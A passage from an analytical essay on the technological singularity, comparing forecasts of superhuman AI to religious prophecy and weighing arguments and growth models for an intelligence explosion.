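Geraci distinguishes between apocalyptic and merely eschatological stories. In an apocalyptic story, this world ends so that a better one can begin. Such stories were originally meant to comfort people who were suffering. Hollywood films about the destruction of the world are merely eschatological, because nothing better follows.

By that test, Kurzweil's hopeful story is apocalyptic and the catastrophic one isn't. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everybody, leaving no new age for people.

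Thelot fits the catastrophic story into a religious pattern of six stages. The world is imperfect, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, and humanity comes close to destruction before a saviour intervenes and brings in utopia. She casts superintelligence as the Antichrist and the researcher who makes it safe as the saviour, and she describes the cataclysm as inevitable and a necessary step towards paradise. I don't think this describes what people like Yudkowsky believe. Her account combines the catastrophe that pessimists fear with the utopia that optimists expect. The pessimists don't see the cataclysm as a step towards anything, and they campaign to stop it, which would make little sense if they thought it inevitable.

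The Book of Jonah is a better religious parallel. Jonah tells Nineveh that it has forty days left, the people change their ways, and God spares them. A warning like this succeeds when the disaster doesn't happen, so a successful warning is hard to tell afterwards from a false alarm.

The hopeful and catastrophic stories both assume that AI will become far more capable than people. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues that predictions of doom therefore "serve the same interests" as predictions of salvation, according to Religion News Service. His argument is plausible for publicity, since both kinds of prediction make the product sound immensely powerful, but less so for policy, because a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI would be very bad for the companies trying to build it.

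Vinge thought extinction might not be the worst outcome. Minds roughly equal to ours might survive as components of larger ones, each devoted to a single task with an intensity we would consider insane. This is the closest his essay comes to describing hell, though these minds are not being punished.

### Did the idea come from religion?

The historian David Noble proposed the most direct explanation of how the singularity acquired its religious features, which these likenesses alone don't explain. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that Western technology and Christian hope have been intertwined since the Middle Ages, when some monks began to see practical crafts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon wrote that the arts and sciences could restore the power over nature that Adam had lost along with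 his innocence. Noble traced the same hope through nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

His evidence is strong for the devout inventors and weaker for the secular ones, who may want to live longer for the same reasons as anyone else. He also complained that engineers in search of transcendence neglect ordinary needs. The science journalist John Horgan (2025) makes much the same complaint in *The Singularity Cult*, his account of Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Horgan recalls telling Kurzweil in a 2008 debate that medicine had made little progress against cancer and schizophrenia. He once found the singularity funny, but takes it seriously now that some of the richest men in the world believe in versions of it. Becker's work led him to see the movement as a mutant form of capitalism whose adherents want endless growth in money, territory and life, an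 explanation that doesn't depend on the movement having religious roots.

The German philosopher Karl Löwith made a more general claim in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the ancient Greeks mostly expected events to repeat themselves, as the seasons do, while Jews and Christians came to see history as a single story that moves towards a fulfilment, in which the later parts give the earlier ones their meaning. In his view, modern believers in progress, such as Condorcet and Marx, kept this story but removed God, a claim known as the secularisation thesis. Löwith meant it as a criticism, because he thought they had kept the Christian hope that history will end well without the reason for it, which was God's promise.

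Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Matthew counts 42 generations from Abraham to Christ. If the age of the Son also lasts 42 generations, of thirty years each, it ends in 1260, and many of Joachim's followers expected the age of the Holy Spirit to begin that year.

Kurzweil's six epochs fit Löwith's thesis well, because their purpose becomes clear only at the end. Like Joachim, Kurzweil found a pattern in the past, extended it, and concluded that he was living shortly before the turning point. Löwith would also point out that the word "destiny" has no place in physics. Matter has produced brains, but a chart of key events doesn't establish that matter exists in order to produce them.

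### Blumenberg's reply

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked the secularisation thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularisation" once meant the state's seizure of church property, and he thought the thesis still suggested that modern ideas were stolen from religion. To prove the charge, a critic would have to identify a particular religious idea, show that it belonged to religion in the first place, and trace how it passed into secular thought, because a likeness between two stories is not enough.

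He also thought that the two stories differ in structure. In Christian teaching the end breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from within history as each generation adds to what it inherited. On his account, the modern idea of progress began with astronomers who needed observations from many lifetimes and with writers who thought the ancients might be surpassed. Neither group was offering a theory of all history.

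Blumenberg still had to explain why theories of progress later came to sound so much like religion. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When its answer stopped convincing them, they stretched the modest idea of progress to answer the same question. He called this "reoccupation". The modern answer takes the place of the Christian one but has different content.

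The modest sense of progress fits most of what Kurzweil wrote better than Löwith's thesis does. He started with charts to time his inventions. He reached the sixth epoch by treating the price of computing as a guide to the purpose of the universe, and it is a poor one. His calculation of 2045 does not depend on that epoch.

Blumenberg's contrast between a change from inside history and an interruption from outside doesn't settle how to classify Vinge's singularity. The singularity arises inside history, from competition and better hardware, but then it breaks with everything before it, as the end does in Christian teaching.

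Oliver Krüger, a professor of the study of religions at Fribourg, may have found the kind of evidence Blumenberg demanded. In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), he traces the ideas behind the movement, including those of the Jesuit priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard described evolution as the birth of matter, then life, then mind, which finally converge in a divine "Omega Point". In a 2024 article in *Religion*, Krüger points out that these stages match the first three of Kurzweil's epochs and the last one. Kurzweil doesn't say where he got them, but the match is close enough to make borrowing likely, perhaps through the many writers Teilhard influenced. The convergence at the end is better evidence of borrowing than the earlier stages, since anyone listing the main events of the past would probably put matter, life and mind in that order.

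Krüger traces other parts of the singularity idea to other sources. He finds the claim that progress accelerates in Enlightenment writers, and he connects Vinge's impassable boundary with black holes and the American idea of the frontier. He also thinks the singularity had a practical use. Around 2008, it became clear that copying a human mind into a computer was a long way off, and the singularity let believers leave the details to a future superintelligence.

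Krüger rejects the choice between a religious and a secular origin. Many eighteenth-century British thinkers, including the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley, thought that God was carrying out his plan through scientific progress, whereas Löwith and Blumenberg both treated secular progress and Christian hope as rivals. Krüger finds the same range of views today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its almost millenarian overtones, while some theologians dismiss the whole movement as a counterfeit of their faith. Krüger argues that each camp defines itself against the other, and that both ignore the groups in between, such as the Christians, Mormons and Buddhists who want to use technology to transcend human limits.

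### What AI company leaders say

Krysta Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, asked Kurzweil whether he considers AI his religion, and he eventually said "Yes". The people who run AI companies are usually more careful, but Sam Altman of OpenAI has called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". Horgan reports that Altman also said a really powerful superintelligence would make climate change fairly easy to deal with, which is a good example of Krüger's point about leaving the details to the superintelligence.

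Geraci told Fauria that this way of talking used to be strange and is now everywhere. He attributes the change partly to money, since nobody earned much from the fantasy twenty years ago and Altman now has a financial reason to say that human-level AI is close. Geraci also believes that people are religious by nature and that Silicon Valley, having given up ordinary religion, has found a substitute. This second explanation would be hard to test, because almost any strong enthusiasm could count as the substitute.

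Other executives use the comparison against their competitors. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained, on a podcast where he was promoting the company's own AI, that people in the industry who talk about building "one true AI" seem to think they are creating God. The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to pause the most powerful systems, calls the race to build them a "pseudoreligious pursuit".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has tried to avoid religious language. In a 2024 essay about how well AI could turn out, he objected to people who speak as if they were prophets leading everyone to salvation, and he wrote about "powerful AI" instead of the singularity. He still predicted that it might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, possibly within five to ten years. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses the dangers and warns against thinking about them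 "in a quasi-religious way". It defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which people can at least check.

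## Does the religious resemblance count against the forecast?

Most critics who compare the singularity to religion mean it as an objection. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the dispute between believers and sceptics, notes that many critics view the singularity as a religious idea, and that some mock it as another apocalyptic fantasy of the kind mystics and cults produce. The argument seems to be that the forecast resembles religious teaching about the end of history, which people accept because of their hopes and fears, whatever the evidence. On this view, people accept the forecast for the same reason, so it is unfounded.

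### The argument from origin

The forecast may be true even if believers accept it out of hope or fear. Judging a claim by its origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, thought scientists liked the idea because of the Book of Genesis. The resemblance was real, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind.

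Yudkowsky gave this sort of answer when the journalist John Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky said Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world by psychoanalysing people.

Some religious critics also recognize that whether people worship AI is a separate question from whether the forecast is true. Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, asks whether a cult that worshipped advanced aliens would still be guilty of idolatry if superior aliens landed on Earth. He thinks human-level AI is unattainable, but he has to argue for that separately, by claiming that the human mind is not a mechanical device. People can also combine the forecast with their existing religion. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, holds that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible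 with religious views.

The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which is valuable for what it reveals about the anxieties and hopes of its age. That is a reasonable way to read a novel, but Kurzweil's forecast can be checked, because he gave a year for a machine that passes for a person and bet money on it.

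The resemblance may still provide a useful base rate. People have announced many dates for the end of the world, and all those that have passed were wrong, so it is reasonable to start out sceptical of a new one. But most of those dates came from scripture or visions and few came from measurements, so the record is weaker evidence about forecasts like Kurzweil's. Von Foerster's forecast did come from measurements, and it failed too. Forecasts of human extinction are also bound to have a perfect record of failure, because nobody would be left to record a success.

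### Belief that ignores the evidence

A stronger objection concerns how much weight to give other people's belief in a singularity. Most of us can't check the technical arguments about AI, so we rely partly on the fact that well-informed people accept them. The weight their belief deserves depends on how much more likely they would be to hold it if a singularity were coming than if it were not.

Suppose you initially give a singularity this century a 20 per cent chance. If 60 per cent of informed people would believe in it if it were coming, and 20 per cent would if it weren't, then learning that one of them believes in it should raise your estimate to 43 per cent. If 60 per cent would believe in it either way, your estimate should stay at 20 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer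 Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he regards the theorem as a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thinking, so he would probably accept the method.

This objection can cancel the weight of the believers' opinion, but it can't easily push the estimate below 20 per cent. That would require people to be more likely to believe in a singularity when it wasn't coming than when it was, and it is hard to see why they would be. The objection also doesn't affect evidence that other people can check, such as chip prices and test results.

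One way to test whether people would believe regardless of the evidence is to see how they respond when it changes. Kurzweil does badly, since he has kept 2045 even though computing has become cheaper much more slowly than he forecast. Forecasters who follow the field closely do better, since most moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Yudkowsky has changed his mind about something more basic than a date. In the 1990s he wanted to hasten the singularity, but he now campaigns to prevent it because he concluded that a superhuman machine would not automatically care about people. Wishful thinking doesn't explain that change well, although frightening beliefs can also be attractive.

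The sociologist James Hughes takes a position between the critics and the believers. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that millennial thinking, the expectation of a final catastrophe or a perfected age, distorts people's judgement of real dangers. Optimists assume that history is heading somewhere good and overlook risks, pessimists become fatalistic, and either group may come to think that a chosen few will save everyone else. But Hughes doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary, and he thinks the same impulse can move people to prevent them. His view suggests checking forecasters for these distortions. A writer who gives probabilities and says what could avert the disaster shows fewer of them than one who calls it inevitable.

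### What happens when the date passes

Critics who say that believers never change their minds often rely on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group. In their account, the group had made little effort to recruit anyone before the date. When no saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers eagerly sought publicity. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. On their theory, people who have given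 up a lot for a belief can reduce that discomfort by winning converts.

The account in *When Prophecy Fails* is probably wrong about the most important facts. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared it with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. A magazine printed two of its letters in the autumn of 1954, and one of them announced a book of Martin's teachings. The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the book presents as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to arrive, Martin talked to an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which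 the book presents as vigorous recruiting. After the flood failed to come, Kelly reports, Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the flood failed to come, Riecken made a sarcastic remark about one of her messages and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him. Riecken admitted to Laughead that he was struggling with doubt, and Laughead replied with a long speech about why he had to keep believing. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up and wrote the message that explained why there was no flood.

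Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, object to Kelly's further claim that the psychologists misled their readers on purpose. They quote notes in which Riecken tells people that he doesn't receive messages, and they suggest that he made a careless remark at four in the morning because he was tired. They may be right about his motives, but if an observer helped cause the crucial event, the study can't show how believers behave when left to themselves.

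In a separate survey of the literature, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that scholars have overestimated survival because surviving groups are easier to find. *When Rituals Fail* describes the Millerites, Americans who expected the world to end on a calculated day in 1844. Many left the movement when it didn't. It also cites a distinction between public certainty and private doubt, so a group's official statements may be a poor guide to what its members think.

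Kelly also found that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one person's revelations. By analogy, the singularity movement would probably survive a missed date, since it appeals to science. Its survival could also be justified, because a forecaster can be wrong about when a process will happen but right that it will.

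Setting a new date doesn't show bad faith. Scientists often do this, and the researchers who refitted von Foerster's curve got dates from 2030 to 2052. It matters more whether the forecaster becomes less confident or changes the method that failed. Kurzweil didn't have to do either, because he counted near misses as successes by calling them "essentially correct".

### Is the belief an act of faith?

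Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, turned the charge that belief in the singularity is religious into an argument with explicit premises. He first made it with Alexander Bringsjord in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), then expanded it with a third author, Paul Bello. The 2011 paper starts from "weighty-and-unseen" propositions, which imply an extremely important being or event that nobody has yet observed. Many Christian doctrines fit this description, and the claim that a singularity will happen within about a century easily does too.

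They then allow three bases for believing such a proposition. A rationalist requires a proof or, in a more moderate version, an argument whose steps are evident. An empiricist requires direct perception of it. A fideist believes without evidence, or even against it, as the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard recommended. The Bringsjords argue that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail and that what we perceive counts against it, because a bright toddler in 2011 could talk far better than any machine. They conclude that believers are fideists, and that fideism has no place in science. In the expanded version, all three authors say that their conclusion is about the believers and would stand even if the singularity happened.

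The philosopher David Chalmers set out the main argument they had to defeat in 2010. He argued that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI as intelligent as people within centuries, more intelligent AI within years or decades of that, and AI far beyond human intelligence soon after. He supported the first step by arguing that if the brain is a machine and we will eventually be able to emulate it, we will be able to build something as intelligent. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do so too.

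The three critics replied that the first step isn't certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. In that case, ordinary computers would never reach our level. Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the singularity, answered that there is little evidence for such powers. But even if he were wrong, the critics' objection would be weak, because it shows only that Chalmers's first step could be false. Chalmers hadn't claimed that it was certain, and a belief can be reasonable without being certain.

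Vinge objected to the standard of proof. In a response, he wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics and that experiments can rarely settle questions about future technology, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also cheerfully accepted some fideism, or reliance on faith, among entrepreneurs, because without it we would have fewer failures but lose or delay many good inventions.

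A simpler objection appears in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, where a reader on the forum LessWrong points out that Bringsjord acknowledges arguments for the singularity and promises to debunk them. If believers have arguments, they are not believing without reasons. Their reasons may be bad, but then the critic should explain what is wrong with them. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, does this by separately examining the claims that make up the singularity hypothesis, such as the claim that self-improvement will keep accelerating.

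The 2011 observation about the toddler, which counted against the singularity, no longer holds, because language models can now discuss tax law and write working programs. This is far from enough to show that an intelligence explosion will happen. But a critic who thought the toddler was evidence then should give some weight to the change now. Otherwise, the critic's own belief starts to look independent of the evidence.

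### Inevitability and the race

The charge of faith fits people who call the singularity inevitable much better than those who call it likely. Fisher and Severini draw this distinction among transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society. Strong transformationalists think the change is bound to happen, and Vinge's argument from competition puts him in this group. Weak transformationalists give it a probability. Bostrom, for instance, argued in 2009 that a "posthumanity" would come if technological trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, and he thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

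Fisher and Severini find teleology, the idea that history is heading towards a goal, in both groups. Kurzweil is open about it. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, attributes the growth of technology to demand, costs and incentives, but in their reading he still treats technology as a single force with a fate of its own. Their case against Bostrom is more indirect. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used surveys of experts to estimate that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and only 31 per cent of the people approached for the more recent survey replied. Fisher and Severini suspect that many people in such a sample already believed in the singularity, and that the surveys recorded this belief as data.

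That is a fair criticism of the survey's sample, but the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who were chosen for their past accuracy, also put human-level AI around mid-century, assuming it comes before 2100.

Fisher and Severini think that believing human-level AI is approaching requires three assumptions: that non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They say that being certain of all three takes something closer to faith in technology than to science. This describes Kurzweil well, but not someone who expects human-level AI because AI systems have improved quickly over the past few years, and who has no opinion about the long run of history. Good's argument doesn't need the second assumption either.

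Belief in inevitability also affects behavior, because companies and governments that think somebody will certainly build human-level AI each have a strong reason to get there first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

This complicates the earlier question of how much other people's belief counts as evidence. Martin's followers could not bring about a flood by expecting one, whereas investors who expect human-level AI pay for the research that might produce it. If such AI is possible, their belief makes the forecast somewhat more likely to come true, even if they hold it for bad reasons. But if the outcome depends on what competitors believe, it isn't inevitable in Vinge's sense, because governments and companies could decide to act differently.

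### Popper on prophecy

Fisher and Severini mention that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. The philosopher Karl Popper made "historicism" a term of criticism in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where it means the belief that social science can discover the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course.

Popper thought scientific predictions are normally conditional. For example, water will boil if you heat it enough under ordinary pressure. A historical prophecy, such as the claim that capitalism will collapse, is unconditional. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without conditions, but Popper said this works only because the solar system, unlike human societies, is nearly isolated from outside influences and repeats its movements.

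He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later, von Foerster and his students extrapolated population growth to infinity. The growth rate peaked three years after they published.

Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. Anyone who could say today exactly what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper thought this limit applied to machines as well as people, since neither can predict its own future results.

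The argument rules out less than it seems to. We can't know the content of a discovery in advance, but we can sometimes estimate how often discoveries will come. Chip engineers in 1990 didn't know which techniques they would use in 2005, yet their industry's trend was a good guide to how powerful the chips would be. A forecaster who gives a probability also claims much less than the prophets Popper had in mind.

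Good's intelligence explosion survives the argument because it depends on testable conditions, such as whether each improvement makes the next one too hard. Vinge's prediction horizon also survives, but it is less unusual if Popper is right that people can never foresee their own discoveries. Every generation would then have faced some kind of horizon, and people have still made useful predictions.

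Only part of Kurzweil's forecast meets Popper's standard for scientific prediction. His price curve does, because it is a conditional projection. The decade he allowed for software is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, which Popper thought nobody could make scientifically. His talk of destiny is prophecy in Popper's sense.

But confident forecasts of continuity have the same problem. Someone who says that no machine will match human intelligence this century is predicting what researchers will fail to discover in more than seventy years. Modis also treated a pattern in past data, the S-curve, as a law. Some sceptics avoid this mistake. Fisher and Severini cite the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distrusts long-range predictions about technology in general, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Their caution is consistent,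 but it gives them no grounds for predicting that the 2040s will be ordinary.

A sceptic can make conditional predictions too. An economist might say that AI will take decades to raise output much, as long as people have to reorganise firms' work around it first. That prediction can be tested, and it could fail if AI systems became able to do the reorganising themselves.

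## Why might past trends be no guide to what AI does?

Popper warned that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Past growth rates all date from a time when people came up with all the ideas. If AI systems start doing research, that condition will end, and those rates may be a poor guide to what follows.

### The argument and its premises

At its most defensible, the argument has five premises.

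1. Lasting growth in what people can produce comes mainly from new ideas, such as better crops, engines and drugs.
2. Until now, new ideas have come from human minds. A researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, thinks about as fast as her ancestors did, and can't be copied.
3. This slow supply of researchers has largely set the pace of growth.
4. AI systems could do the research instead, and a company can copy them in minutes, run them faster and redesign them.
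5. When the cause of a regularity changes, the regularity is weak evidence about what happens next.

So if AI takes over research, past growth rates will be weak evidence about later ones. We can't infer from this whether growth will then be fast or slow.

The argument's doubtful claims are that a shortage of researchers limited past growth and that machines can relieve the shortage. Rich countries have employed more and more researchers since 1960 without growing faster, so the supply of researchers can't be the only limit. If growth depended mostly on how quickly firms put ideas to use, a large increase in new ideas would affect it less than the argument suggests.

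In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI systems become as good as experts at AI research and development (R&D) and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concede that earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, since better chips run better tools for designing chips, but they expect AI to do a larger share of the work.

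Good applied the idea to machine design alone, and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his claim but point out that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the machines may have to wait for something they can't supply.

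Vinge's version of the argument is about the speed of trial and error. People can try out an action in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test a change by letting animals live or die. He thought machines that simulate the world much faster than we do would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. His premises don't fully support his prediction horizon, the point past which he thought we could not foresee the future. Old growth rates might become useless for forecasting while physics and the time it takes to build a power station still constrain what happens.

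Popular Science complained that Vinge's singularity arrives through sheer momentum, because computers are improving so quickly. That is a fair criticism of the dates he predicted, but the premises above would hold even if chips stopped improving.

### Chalmers and his defeaters

Chalmers's 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gives the most careful version of the argument. Its three stages are AI (human level), AI+ (anything above human level) and AI++ (as far above us as we are above mice). Chalmers expects each to arrive "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

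He argues that AI will probably lead to AI+, because people are likely to build AI by an extendible method, one that they can improve to get better results. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't improve the process to get more intelligent children. Training AI models has been extendible so far, because larger models trained on more data have performed better.

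To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and after fifty such steps the result is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a unit for intelligence in which these percentages make sense. He answers that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself in this way, provided other important abilities rise with it.

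Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for whatever keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Active prevention is already happening on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers treats other obstacles separately, such as a limit on possible intelligence or returns that diminish until the process stalls.

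The clause about defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. The argument gives no probability that the defeaters will be absent, and someone who expects governments to ban the relevant research can accept every premise. We also can't work out how long fifty steps of 10 per cent would take, because each step might take twice as long as the one before.

### The exponent that decides

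*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) diagrams a loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI again, but cautions that such a structure "supplies no growth law by itself". How the loop behaves over time depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next.

Let A be the research capability of the machines, and suppose that it grows as

dA/dt = cA^p

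where c sets the speed and p is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of cA^(p − 1). As with von Foerster's equation, growth is exponential if p is exactly 1, and A reaches infinity on a definite date if p is above 1. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises.

If A starts at 1 and c = 0.1, capability first grows at 10 per cent a year. After t years, A is (1 + 0.05t)² if p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) if p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² if p = 1.5. The table gives the year capability reaches each level.

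| Capability | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 1,024 | 620 | 69.3 | 19.4 |
| Infinity | never | never | 20 |

After three years the values are 1.32, 1.35 and 1.38, and no real measure of AI capability is precise enough to tell them apart.

The exponent combines two facts about research. Suppose that

dA/dt = cR^λ A^φ

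where R is research effort. λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If it is 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress, since some of them duplicate one another's work. φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. If it is 1, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year, and if it is lower, the percentage shrinks.

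With a fixed team of people, p equals φ. If machines do the research, and doubling their capability has the same effect as doubling the team, then R rises in proportion to A and p becomes λ + φ. Automation therefore raises p by λ, but growth explodes only if p exceeds 1. If λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, automation raises p from 0.5 to 1.2 and growth explodes. If φ is 0.2 instead, p rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and progress still slows down even though machines do all the research.

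Economists often combine λ and φ into a single number, the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is. When a technology improves at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, so economists can estimate r from historical data.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

Thorstad thinks past trends make a singularity very unlikely. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) he points out that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field anyone has measured. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the density of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

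The example supports him less than it seems to. Over that period chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, which makes r about 5. If better chips had brought a proportionate increase in chip researchers, chip progress would have sped up despite diminishing returns. For the American economy as a whole, the same study's figures give an r of about a third, which would easily rule out an explosion. Diminishing returns exist almost everywhere, but their steepness varies enormously, and the question is how steep they are in AI research.

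Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who looked at past progress in three subfields of AI and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it down. Chan and colleagues say the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

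Thorstad's stronger point is that an explosion needs r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and a value measured in a field's easy early years may not last. Some improvements have an obvious ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues note, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

He also argues that capability grows much more slowly than its inputs. For example, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. That is true, but the pattern depends on the unit. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The objection has to rest on a measure that matters for research, such as how much faster a team with the system makes discoveries.

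His reply to Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, since a modest difference in intelligence made an enormous difference to what Turing could design. But Turing and the average person faced the same unsolved problems, whereas each generation in a chain of ever better designers uses up some of the easier discoveries and leaves harder ones for the next.

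### Bottlenecks

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), describe Good's explosion with an equation like the one above, in which machine intelligence becomes infinite if the exponent is even slightly greater than 1. They then ask how the explosion would affect the economy if machines still couldn't do some essential work.

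Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for work that AI can do and 10 for work that only people can do, and neither kind of work can replace the other. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does its part a thousand times as fast, the project takes just over 10 days, nearly all of them spent on the work that only people can do. However fast AI does its part, the whole project can't go more than ten times as fast.

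The limit disappears if machines take over the remaining 10 days. Aghion and his co-authors show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can settle into steady growth. Tractors, looms and calculators might have sustained growth in this way for two centuries without speeding it up. This is a good reason to doubt that automating some research is enough to cause a break from past trends, but it doesn't cover the case where machines run out of tasks to take over.

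The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence points against an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher would still have to wait for them, although she might find a way to improve a model without retraining it.

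More money can relieve some bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson and three economists find that automation can offset diminishing returns through two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research helps others, and in the second, higher output pays for more research. The second loop is already running on a small scale. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But investment can't outgrow the economy for long unless the economy also starts growing much faster.

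### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of a past

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about how to forecast the singularity. Hanson wanted to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. There is good evidence for this method in everyday cases. In one experiment, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days and took about 55, so a student would have made a better prediction by asking how long other people's theses took than by thinking through the details of her own.

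Hanson based his forecast on the economy's earlier jumps to farming and industry. Each spread through many places and trades, and no single inventor could keep the gains. He therefore expected a break from AI to be fast but shared, and thought it very unlikely that one project would race ahead of the rest of the world.

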